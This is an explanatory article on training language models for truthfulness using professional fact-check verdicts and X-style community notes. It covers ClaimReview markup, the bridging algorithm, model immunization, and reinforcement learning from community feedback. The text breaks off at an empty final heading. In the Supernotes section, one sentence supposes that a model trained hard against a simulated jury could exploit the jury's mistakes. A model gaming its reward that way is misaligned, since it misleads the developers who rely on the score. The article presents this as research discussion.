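# Fact-check labels and community notes as training data for truthful AI

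## Fact-checks and community notes, and how they enter a model's training

Fact-check verdicts and community notes are public judgements on claims people make online. A fact-check verdict is a professional fact-checker's published rating of a claim, such as "false" or "half true". A community note is a short, sourced comment that a volunteer writes on a social media post. The platform shows the note to the public only if other volunteers' ratings of it meet the platform's rule. Both are text with a judgement attached, so they could be used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. These models learn from enormous collections of text and can repeat the errors in it. Developers who want more truthful models have to decide whether to train on these judgements and which ones to trust.

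### What a fact-check contains

In a fact-check article, a journalist quotes a claim, identifies who made it, presents the evidence and gives a verdict. Many publishers also add ClaimReview, a block of code in the web page that repeats the main points in fixed fields so that software can read them. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, a guide for web publishers, gives an invented example in which the claim is "The world is flat". Other fields give the claimant (a "Square World Society"), the date of the claim, the article where it appeared and the organisation that checked it. The rating is 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the label "False". The code links to the fact-check article but doesn't include its evidence, so a dataset built from the code alone has claims and verdicts without reasons.

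Google requires the verdict in words and only recommends a numeric rating. It warns that publishers' rating schemes differ in subtle ways, particularly in the middle of the scale. A verdict can also be a whole sentence, like the sample in Google's guide that reads "Mostly true in the specifics, although the overall claim is somewhat misleading". Anyone who merges verdicts from several publishers has to decide where a sentence like that belongs on a five-point scale.

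Fact-checkers have used the markup since 2015. In *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the number of fact-checks carrying it at over 200,000. A month later Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, put the number at more than 250,000. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop displaying these pages specially in its search results. Google (2025) said that few people used the feature and that the change did not affect the markup's use outside Search. Schema.org, which maintains the standard, still counted between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains with the *claimReviewed* field in August 2026. Poynter reports that some fact-checkers now use the markup to give cues to chatbots.

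### What a community note contains

On X, formerly Twitter, a note can be up to 280 characters long and must include a link to a source. According to X's instructions for developers, the writer also classifies the post as "misinformed or potentially misleading" or "not misleading", picks reasons if it is misleading, and states whether the source is trustworthy. Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads can be up to 500 characters long and must also include a link, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

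Other contributors then rate the note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that X lets them rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A scoring method called the bridging algorithm favours notes that win approval from people who usually disagree. It gives each note a helpfulness score, which is roughly the support that remains after adjusting for raters' leniency and viewpoint. The note's status depends on this score.

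There are three statuses, which R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by an American think tank, lays out clearly:

- **Currently Rated Helpful.** X shows the note under the post. This is a displayed note.
- **Currently Rated Not Helpful.** The algorithm had enough ratings to judge, and the judgement went against the note, typically because it was inaccurate, poorly sourced or unnecessary.
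- **Needs More Ratings.** The note has no verdict and stays hidden from the public. This is an unresolved note, and most notes end up here.

An unresolved note may have hardly any ratings, or it may have dozens of mostly positive ratings but support from only one political side. Both get the same status, although only the second has been rated enough to show that it lacks support across political lines.

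A note's status can also change. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which reached "helpful" about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account Shadow of Ezra then asked its roughly 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote the note down, and after about a day it returned to "needs more ratings". The note would therefore have a different label in data downloaded on the first evening than in data downloaded a week later.

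A fact-check verdict also differs from a note's status in what it judges, because fact-checkers rate the claim and contributors rate the note. To get a label for the post itself, a developer has to combine two fields. If the note's writer classified the post as misleading, and people who usually disagree found the note helpful, the post is probably misleading. But an unhelpful rating doesn't show that the post is accurate, since it may be a bad note on a false post. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues on X's team explain that they avoid the words "fact check" because they want to supply context and leave the conclusion to the reader.

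The two sources overlap. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Borenstein and colleagues found that about one note in twenty cites a professional fact-checking source, so some fact-checkers' work reaches the notes data second-hand.

### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It began with 500 contributors, and readers had to visit a separate site to see the notes. Baxter and colleagues recall that a note at first counted as valid if 84% of its raters found it helpful. The team used ratings from this pilot to test other rules, then chose bridging because it performed best and was hard to manipulate.

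Notes began appearing publicly under posts in the autumn of 2022. Asterisk's interviewer says they launched in the United States in October and globally in December. R Street Institute says the program was renamed Community Notes and began displaying notes publicly in November, then expanded internationally in phases over the next two years.

Meta followed in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace fact-checkers with notes in X's style. He argued that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, as quoted by the Australian university UTS (2025). Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The programme continues elsewhere for now, but Meta is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and intends to move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident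 that notes work. In 2025 YouTube was also testing notes on videos, and TikTok was introducing a similar feature called Footnotes, according to *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025).

Also in 2025, X began letting automated accounts, called AI note writers, submit notes through its programming interface. People still do all the rating. The automated notes appear in the public data from September 2025, and R Street Institute counted 31,464 of them by March 2026, written by 24 accounts and making up 7.4% of all notes in those months. A developer who trains on recent notes is therefore training partly on the output of other models, but can filter those notes out because X marks the automated accounts in its enrolment data.

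### Four routes into a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs.

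To see what each stage does with a correction, suppose a post claims that a video of a bombing shows last night's attack, but the footage is two years old. Baxter and colleagues give this type of error as one that even political opponents often agree on. A fact-checker investigates and publishes the verdict "False". A contributor writes a note with a link to the original upload, and X displays the note.

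Fact-checks and community notes can enter a model's training as text in its pretraining corpus. A web crawler, a program that collects pages, copies the fact-check article and may also copy the original post or a news site that repeated the claim. The model learns to predict all of this text in the same way. No signal in training ranks the article above the post, and "False" is just another word that tends to occur near the claim. If the crawler saved the post before the note appeared, that copy contains the error without the correction.

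A developer can turn the record into a **labelled pair**, an example with a question and an approved answer. With the fact-check, the input is the claim. An output of "False" trains the model to classify claims, while a longer reply about where the footage came from trains it to give explanations. With the note, the input is the post and the output is the text of the note, which trains the model to write notes. An unresolved note gives the developer no label to put in the output.

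Fact-checks and notes can also be used to reward a model during training. The model writes its own answers about the video, and training favours those that score well. A simple scheme would give a point to each answer that agrees with the fact-checker's verdict. For notes, Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model predicts how various types of users would rate a draft note, and the system uses these predictions to estimate the draft's helpfulness score, which becomes the reward. X already gives the operators of AI note writers some of the data this method needs. For each note an account has submitted, X returns counts of helpful and not-helpful ratings, grouped by the raters' position on the algorithm's viewpoint scale.

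**As a source at the moment of answering.** A user asks the chatbot whether the video is real. The system searches the web, finds the fact-check or the note, and adds its text to the model's input, and the model replies from it. The model's parameters don't change, so the correction lasts for only one conversation, but it can concern an event that took place after training ended. Many people use chatbots this way. Indicator reports that, between March and September 2025, researchers counted 447,083 posts on X that tagged Grok to check another post. This route doesn't itself involve training, but a developer can also train a model to search well and stay faithful to what it finds, and then the quality of the retrieved correction affects the reward.

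### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one believes to be true and not hiding it. People who discuss these methods often treat "truthful" and "honest" as synonyms when they describe the models they want. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right.

The bombing video illustrates the difference between honesty and truth. A model trained on the post without a correction might strongly favour "last night" in its internal estimate. Answering "last night" would then be honest but false. If training has also rewarded the model for debunking whatever users ask about, it might instead answer "two years old", which is true but dishonest because it contradicts the model's own estimate.

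Calibration can only be measured across many answers. If a model labels a hundred answers about the dates of videos "90% sure" and 60 of them are correct, it is badly overconfident, even if every answer reports its best estimate. A calibrated model would have labeled them "60% sure". A model can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, which means declining to answer or answering "I don't know", but abstaining is dishonest when the model has a good estimate and withholds it.

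A fact-checker's label is direct evidence only about truthfulness, because it describes the claim. To train a model for honesty, a developer also needs some measure of the model's own estimate of whether the claim was true.

### What developers have disclosed

X's community notes data are unusually open. X publishes all notes, ratings and contributor data every day, together with the scoring code, and invites anyone to audit the system. Outside researchers can therefore train models on the ratings. For its seven-month study, R Street Institute could work with 423,915 notes and more than 35 million ratings. Meta offers no comparable download. Its public list, *Helpful Community Notes*, has around 50 notes from the past 24 hours, and people who log in can see a fuller feed.

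Whether the large developers do so is less clear. The obvious candidate is xAI, the company behind Grok, which now calls itself SpacexAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, who also owns X, boasted in 2023 that Grok had "real-time access to info via the X platform", as Fortune (2023) reported. That describes retrieval and doesn't establish whether Grok was trained on X data. The main document on training is SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated in August for Grok 4.6. It lists X posts among the training text, excluding posts by users who have opted out. It mentions neither Community Notes nor fact-checks, so it doesn't disclose whether the notes under those posts, or the ratings behind them, went into Grok. Musk's ownership of both X and Grok would make it easy to include them, but that is poor evidence that the company did so.

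OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also does not mention fact-checks or community notes. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes the pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected only by broad type. Fact-check articles are ordinary public web pages, so some are very probably in the corpus, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many or whether it gave them any special weight.

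Both companies were filling in a European Commission form. European Union law requires developers to publish such summaries, and the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what it calls a common minimal baseline for them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for domains, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not state which version. Without the website names and the Common Crawl version, an outsider cannot check whether a given fact-checker's archive was in the data.

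A Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires similar high-level summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs, according to LawAI. xAI sued to strike the law down three days before it took effect, the law firm Goodwin (2026) reported. On its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP, an advocacy group that follows the case, said it expected an appeal ruling before the end of 2026. Even if xAI loses, its summary might reveal little about community notes, because the law requires only general sources and characteristics. xAI has disclosed little elsewhere too. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it zero on whether it tells users of its products that their data go into training.

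Little is on record about what developers do, so the debate is mostly about what they should do, with three main positions. Some would train models on the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, who investigate each claim and publish their evidence. Others would train on ratings that agree across political lines. They argue that a correction accepted by opponents is likely to be accurate and more likely to be believed. A third group would reward a model for answers that hold up when checked against evidence, and for admitting when the evidence is too thin to decide.

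## The case for training on professional fact-checks

Supporters of training on fact-checkers' verdicts argue that the usual way of training chatbots rewards truth only indirectly. In preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from raters who compare pairs of answers. Raters also like answers that are helpful or sound confident, so truth is rewarded only when they notice it and care about it. An archive of fact-checks is more direct because developers can use it to train a model on particular false statements.

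### Why explicit falsehoods might help

Training a model to predict web text rewards it for repeating popular errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. They asked several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave a true but useless answer about mirrors being glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues concluded that training objectives other than imitating web text were a more promising remedy than larger models alone.

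Preference training is one such objective, and its record on truth is mixed. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models this way on a public Anthropic dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. Most of the drop came in the preliminary step, when the models learned to copy the answers raters had chosen, rather than the later step that uses the comparisons. This suggests that general-purpose preference data carry little information about truth, but it is weaker evidence against preference training itself. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. But Lin and colleagues list InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, among the later models that did better on TruthfulQA.

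A second argument is that wrong answers can teach a model something that right answers don't. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another copy on questions with wrong answers. Their combined system scores each option *a* for a multiple-choice question *q* as

score(*a*) = log *p*₊(*a* | *q*) − log *p*₋(*a* | *q*)

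where *p*₊ is the probability from the first copy and *p*₋ the probability from the second. It then picks the option with the highest score. An answer does well if the copy trained on correct answers finds it likely and the copy trained on wrong answers doesn't.

On a set of school science questions, the model Mistral-7B got 60% right before any fine-tuning and 66% after training on correct answers. The combined system got 81%. Most of the gain came after a few hundred wrong answers, which cannot contain much science. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers taught it to separate what is true from what only sounds plausible. Plausible errors, such as "salt water" when asked which substance is a compound, worked best, but even unrelated text like "is playing the piano" raised the score to 70%.

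That is encouraging for fact-checks, because fact-checkers usually check only claims that somebody finds plausible. But the evidence is indirect. The benefit came from subtracting the scores of a second copy that had learned to produce wrong answers, and a developer who trains one chatbot to write corrections doesn't do this subtraction. Hamdan and Yuret also tested only multiple-choice questions, because their system can't easily write text. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning, using a separate model to generate wrong solutions with plausible steps for the main model to learn from.

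### Model immunization

The most direct application to fact-checks is "model immunization", proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026. The idea, borrowed from vaccination, is that a small exposure to falsehoods clearly marked as false should help a model resist others later.

The team behind it says corrected falsehoods should make up only 5 to 10% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model processes), with truthful text making up the rest. Each falsehood needs a label and a correction, so that the model learns to reject it rather than repeat it. Developers should quarantine the falsehoods in a separate collection, with a record of each one's source and label that outsiders can audit. The collection should cover many subjects and, ideally, techniques of persuasion such as false dichotomies. The team expects diminishing returns from adding more falsehoods, and more benefit from covering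 new kinds. It also expects models to need "booster shots" as new myths appear.

In the team's first experiment, the input was a false claim and the target output was a brief refutation. A record from LIAR, a dataset of statements rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, shows what such a pair might look like. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, prints the record as a sample. In the speech announcing his run for president, Donald Trump said that gross domestic product (GDP) had been below zero in the last quarter, and added that it was "never below zero". PolitiFact gave this its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". A developer could turn the record into a pair like this:

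| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Input | GDP is never below zero. |
| Target, if the developer keeps only the verdict | False. |
| Target, if the developer keeps the explanation | False. GDP growth was below zero 42 times in 68 years. |

The explanation gives the model a fact it can use elsewhere, not just the one bit of information in the verdict. The example also shows how careless conversion can create an error. GDP, the value of what a country produces, is never below zero. PolitiFact took Trump to mean GDP growth, which is a fair reading of his whole remark, but the input in the table omits the sentence that supports that reading. If the target were the verdict alone, the model would learn to reject a literally true statement. Anyone who converts thousands of fact-checks automatically needs to keep enough context to avoid this.

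### Who labelled the data

Much of this work relies on three older datasets, and professional fact-checkers labelled only one of them.

The LIAR dataset has 12,836 short statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, each rated by a PolitiFact editor on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Wang tried to predict the ratings from the wording of the statements and facts about the speaker, such as party and past record. The best system got 27% right, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common rating. These systems were small networks with little knowledge of the world, so a modern model would have more knowledge to use. Still, it is evidently hard to tell from the wording of a political claim whether it is true, which is a reason to train on the explanation as well as the verdict.

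For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) instead had trained annotators turn sentences from Wikipedia into 185,445 simple claims, altering many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that settled it. Under the strict instructions they were given, "Shakira is Canadian" counts as lacking enough information even if Wikipedia calls her Colombian, because people can hold two citizenships. The training portion has 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones, so a model that rejected everything would do badly on it. But the claims are artificial, and few resemble the rumours that fact-checkers handle.

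TruthfulQA has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and checks by two outside researchers suggested disagreement with 6 to 7% of the answers. Lin's team designed the set to test models that had not trained on it, but they also trained a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers labeled true or false, then used it to judge other models' answers. It agreed with human judges 90 to 96% of the time, which suggests that truth labels can also train an automatic grader, at least for a fixed set of questions.

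### What the immunization experiments found

The immunization team first tried its method on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, using 500 false statements from fact-checking sources. The share of truthful answers rose from 60% to 78% on 100 prompts built around misconceptions, while accuracy on 100 ordinary trivia questions fell from 85% to 84%. The team reported the first change as "nearly 30% (absolute)", but the absolute gain is 18 percentage points and the relative gain is 30%. The truthful part of the training data came from TruthfulQA, which is also about misconceptions. Because the team compared the result only with the original model, the pilot doesn't show how much of the gain came from the 500 corrected falsehoods and how much came from TruthfulQA.

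The revised study is larger and uses 1,611 false claims from LIAR, the fact-checking site Snopes, the news agency AFP and Health Feedback, a site where scientists review health claims. These claims make up 5% of the training data, and truthful question-answer pairs make up the other 95%. The team fine-tuned four open models, which anyone can download and modify. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models kept their general capability. They also rejected an average of 76.0% of false claims that were not used in training, up from 45.8% before fine-tuning.

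Because the test claims were new, the models can't simply have memorised 1,611 corrections, but the rejection test doesn't show whether they learned to tell true claims from false ones. Every claim in it is false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would score 100%. Suppose a model rejected 15% of true claims before training and 45% afterwards. Its rejection rate would then have risen by the same 30 points for true and false claims, and it would be hardly better at telling them apart. The published rejection figures would be the same if it still accepted 85% of true claims.

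The other measurements don't settle the matter. The pilot's trivia questions tested whether the model remembered facts such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, but none of them presented a true claim for it to accept or reject. TruthfulQA is somewhat more informative. In its multiple-choice form, a model has to pick a true answer from a list, so a model that rejects everything scores nothing. But Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to draw out misconceptions, so distrusting whatever sounds familiar works better there than in ordinary conversation. When models write their own answers, the benchmark counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

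The immunization team itself warns that a model might start rejecting true statements because they resemble false ones from its training. In the pilot, many of the answers that still counted as wrong were "overly cautious" refusals or small inaccuracies. The team keeps the dose small to prevent this. That may well work, but only a test with true claims could confirm it. The team could have taken such claims from LIAR, which has more than 4,000 statements rated "true" or "mostly true".

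Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, ran a balanced experiment on a related task. They gave models notices that called for an action, such as making a payment, and recorded whether the models carried it out with simulated tools. They trained two small models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. Control models got the same amount of training on genuine notices alone. The models trained on both kinds carried out fewer harmful requests from unseen scam text messages and fact-checking archives, but they also completed fewer legitimate tasks, to a degree that varied by model. The protection was weaker when the researchers did not first ask the model to rate the notice's credibility. OpenAI models wrote the false notices, so the experiment does not test fact-checkers' labels, but it measures both harmful compliance and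 failure to complete legitimate tasks.

In the same study, Kanaan and colleagues also tried adding a short warning about misinformation to the prompt, without any training. With Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but legitimate actions also fell from 89% to 48%. A test that measured only harmful actions would have missed the second drop and made the warning look like a clear success.

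### Training on explanations and evidence

Other recent projects use more of the fact-check than its verdict. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer et al., 2026) describes a research competition with 26,000 training examples. Each contains a claim, its verdict, the documents the fact-checker consulted and the full fact-check article, which is the target output. The organisers set this task because, in their earlier tests, language models wrote much worse articles than experts did, mainly because the models' articles lacked a coherent argument from the evidence. Since the verdict is part of the input, a model trained this way learns to justify a verdict but not to reach one. If given a wrong verdict, it might write a persuasive article supporting it.

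In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reach the verdict themselves. Their system breaks a claim into questions, searches a store of web documents, answers the questions and then decides. The claims come from AVeriTeC, a dataset that pairs each real-world claim with a verdict and the annotators' questions and answers leading to it. One version of the training rewarded the model only for the right verdict, while the other gave a larger reward if the model's questions and answers also resembled the annotators'.

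| Result across four models | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 63–66% | 69–70% |
| Correct verdict with adequate evidence | 31–39% | 46–48% |

Part of the gap in the second row is an artifact of the benchmark, which also scores evidence by its resemblance to the annotators' work. The gain in the first row, which doesn't have this problem, is smaller but consistent. When the verdict was the only reward, three of the four models were less accurate than HerO, an existing system.

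A likely reason is that a verdict contains too little information to teach a method. *OpenFC* (2026) points out that two attempts with the same verdict earn the same reward, even if the model searched for evidence very differently in each. A model choosing between "supported" and "refuted" will also often be right by luck. To discourage guessing, *Veri-R1* (2025) adds a reward for finding the right evidence and makes the credit for a correct "supported" or "refuted" label depend on whether the model found more than half of that evidence.

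A developer could also give the model fact-checks when it answers, without training on them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. The commercial models of the time were unreliable even with reasoning and web search, but did well when the researchers supplied a curated database of fact-checks. Such a database helps less with claims that no fact-checker has examined. For those claims, the case for training depends on whether the trained model has learned to judge new claims or only to distrust them.

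## The case for training on ratings that cross political lines

If a model learned to judge new claims exactly as PolitiFact's editors would, part of the public would still reject its answers, because many people think fact-checkers are biased. Supporters of community notes therefore prefer to train models on agreement among people who usually disagree.

### Distrust of experts

In the United States, much of the distrust of fact-checkers is on the right. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the bridging algorithm, cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour a particular side. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, said in the interview with Baxter and colleagues that fact-checks were slow and covered few posts, but he thought the bigger problem was that people learn little from a label they think is biased.

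Li and colleagues argue that people trust a note because of who rated it, regardless of who wrote it. X's team has also limited its own power over what happens to a note. In 2024 it said it had no button for promoting or demoting notes and had never changed the status of an individual note.

Twitter's own surveys give this argument some support. Wojcik and colleagues showed people misleading posts with or without a note and asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the pilot's original rule of 84% approval, the figure was 22%. The team used this survey to choose among algorithms, so 41% probably overstates the bridging algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the effect was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats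 and Republicans.

Survey respondents also judged whether the notes were helpful. Compared with the alternatives, bridging raised perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. This narrowed the partisan gap, but nearly 80% of Democrats still found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

### How the bridging algorithm works

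The algorithm starts with a large, mostly empty table that has a row for each rater and a column for each note. A helpful rating counts as 1, a "somewhat helpful" rating as 0.5 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The algorithm then looks for a set of numbers that reproduces the ratings people gave. It predicts each rating, *r*, as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The terms are:

- *μ* (mu) is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
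- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater, who may like more or fewer notes than most people do.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the prediction. If their signs differ, it lowers the prediction.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score, the support that the other terms can't explain.

The algorithm gives each rater and each note one viewpoint number and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings. No one labels the raters or notes as left-wing or right-wing beforehand. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reports that the resulting scale runs roughly from the political left (negative) to the right (positive). Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second viewpoint number, but it barely improved the predictions.

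The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large numbers, which statisticians call regularisation:

0.15 × (*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The penalty pulls every number towards zero, and it is five times heavier on the helpfulness score *i*ₙ than on the viewpoints, so the algorithm uses viewpoint to explain ratings wherever it can. If only right-leaning raters like a note, a positive *f*ₙ fits their ratings with a smaller penalty, and *i*ₙ stays small. If both sides like it, only a high *i*ₙ fits the ratings, because any value of *f*ₙ that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other.

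The 2022 version displayed notes that scored at least 0.40 and marked those at −0.08 or below "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes in between stayed unresolved. *Community Notes by X* gives the same display threshold for the later system, but the threshold rises to 0.50 if enough raters attach the same complaint to a note. X also rejects notes whose own viewpoint number is too extreme. In practice, a note now needs about ten ratings to be displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

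X runs the calculation twice. After the first run, it checks how often each rater's early ratings matched the provisional results and drops raters who matched less than about two-thirds of the time. In 2022, this and a similar filter on note writers removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. The rule is meant to exclude careless or malicious people, but *Community Notes by X* objects that it requires raters both to rate honestly and to predict what others will say. The final scores available to a developer therefore leave out many of the people who disagreed with the provisional results, some of whom may have been right.

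### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of raters, 70% have a viewpoint of +0.8 and 30% have a viewpoint of −0.8. Every rater has average leniency (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *μ* is 0.2. The group rates two notes. One is partisan, with a viewpoint of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.10. The other appeals broadly, with a viewpoint of 0.1 and a score of 0.45.

For a rater in the majority, the predicted rating of the partisan note is 0.2 + 0 + 0.10 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.02. For a rater in the minority, the last term is negative, so the prediction is −0.42. Real ratings run from 0 to 1, so these predictions amount to near-certain approval and near-certain rejection.

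| | Partisan note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating, majority (70%) | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Predicted rating, minority (30%) | −0.42 | 0.57 |
| Average predicted rating | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.40 | Unresolved | Displayed |

The average ratings are close, so a system that ranked notes by average would barely separate them, but their helpfulness scores are far apart.

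If the majority grows to 90% of raters, the partisan note averages 0.88 and ranks above the broadly liked note, which averages 0.71. The partisan note would probably also have passed the old 84% rule, which the broadly liked note would have failed. The helpfulness scores stay at 0.10 for the partisan note and 0.45 for the other, as long as the minority still supplies enough ratings for the algorithm to estimate them.

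### How hard the ratings are to capture

Supporters say that one side can't easily control the label. To push a false note over the threshold, a faction needs approval from people who have a record of disagreeing with it, so recruiting more of its own members isn't enough.

Blocking a note is much easier than getting one displayed, because one side can do it by withholding approval. The Telegram campaign against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy worked this way, and Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports at least twenty other cases in which the same channel or a similar one urged subscribers to rate notes down. A developer should therefore trust a displayed note more than the absence of one.

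A more patient attacker could also fake a viewpoint. A reader of *Community Notes by X* points out that someone who cares only about, for example, Chinese interests could vote with the left or the right on every other subject. The algorithm would place the account on that side, and its approval of a pro-China note could then pass for approval from an opponent. This weakness exists because the algorithm reduces all disagreement to one number.

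A developer shouldn't assume that ratings from before and after March 2022 mean the same thing. Bridging replaced the 84% rule that month, and raters knew the rules had changed. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) shows that Twitter announced the change publicly and in a banner that raters saw while rating.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

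With RLCF, a model could learn from its own drafts. The reward for each draft would be its expected helpfulness score (the *i*ₙ of the formula above). With supervised fine-tuning on displayed notes, the model would learn only from notes that people had already written and approved.

Li's team trained the reward model to predict how different types of user would rate a draft and then combined those predictions, rather than training it to predict the final score directly. That seems sensible, because ratings are far more plentiful than notes and developers can see from the intermediate predictions which side is likely to object to a draft.

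Li and colleagues expect a model that only maximised this score to settle on a safe, bland style, so they suggest an extra reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research. They don't specify how to measure novelty or how much weight to give it. Both choices matter because a note can be novel when it cites a better source, but also when it contains a new error.

Ordinary preference training, which compares outputs in pairs, would give a different result with the same raters. In the worked example, majority raters would prefer the partisan note (1.02 against 0.73), while minority raters would prefer the broadly liked one (0.57 against −0.42). The partisan note would win 70% of the comparisons and get the higher reward, even though its average rating is lower. A reward based on the helpfulness score would favour the broadly liked note by 0.45 to 0.10.

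The result of the comparison depends on who rates the notes. A company that hired a politically balanced panel would get a 50–50 split here, and ordinary preference training would treat the notes as equally good. Balancing the panel removes the majority's advantage, but the reward model still doesn't learn that one note is acceptable to nearly everyone while the other infuriates half the panel.

Some recent projects use community feedback without this step. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model that writes supportive replies to people on Reddit's mental health forums. Its developers paired replies from the same discussion and used upvotes and downvotes to decide which was better. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) calls its method "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". Its preference model learns from citations which of two items the research community received more strongly. In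 both projects, an output can do well by pleasing one large group.

### Supernotes, a forerunner

The simulated raters that RLCF needs already existed when Li and colleagues proposed it. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, had built a system that combines several unresolved notes into a better one.

One example is a post saying President Biden had promised to cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. Contributors had proposed three notes. One said the president had no such power and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another began "He's not going to do it". A third linked to an article about the administration's plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote kept the legal point and the credit report plan but dropped the argumentative tone.

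To produce such a note, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) writes 100 candidates from different subsets of the existing notes. The system discards candidates that sound biased, contain speculation, run too long or add new links. A simulated jury rates the rest. Each juror has a real contributor's viewpoint and leniency, taken from the bridging algorithm, and a neural network trained on Community Notes ratings predicts how that contributor would rate each candidate. The bridging formula turns these predictions into a helpfulness score, and the system selects the candidate with the highest score.

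The team trained and tested the network on 2.1 million ratings. On ratings left out of training, it reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On old posts with several notes, the simulated jury picked the note with the best real ratings 70% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a model trained hard against such a jury could exploit its many mistakes.

De and colleagues then asked people to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Part of that advantage came from having a language model summarise the notes, and part came from the jury. When the alternative was a summary from the same language model without the jury, participants rated the Supernote as more helpful 61.5% of the time.

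Supernotes generates many drafts with GPT-4o-mini and discards most of them, but it doesn't train the model, so GPT-4o-mini gets no better at writing notes. The method also needs existing notes to combine. *GitSearch* (2026), which describes a rival system that searches the web, could use a simplified version of Supernotes on only 54% of its test posts because the others had no notes.

### Whether anyone has trained a model this way

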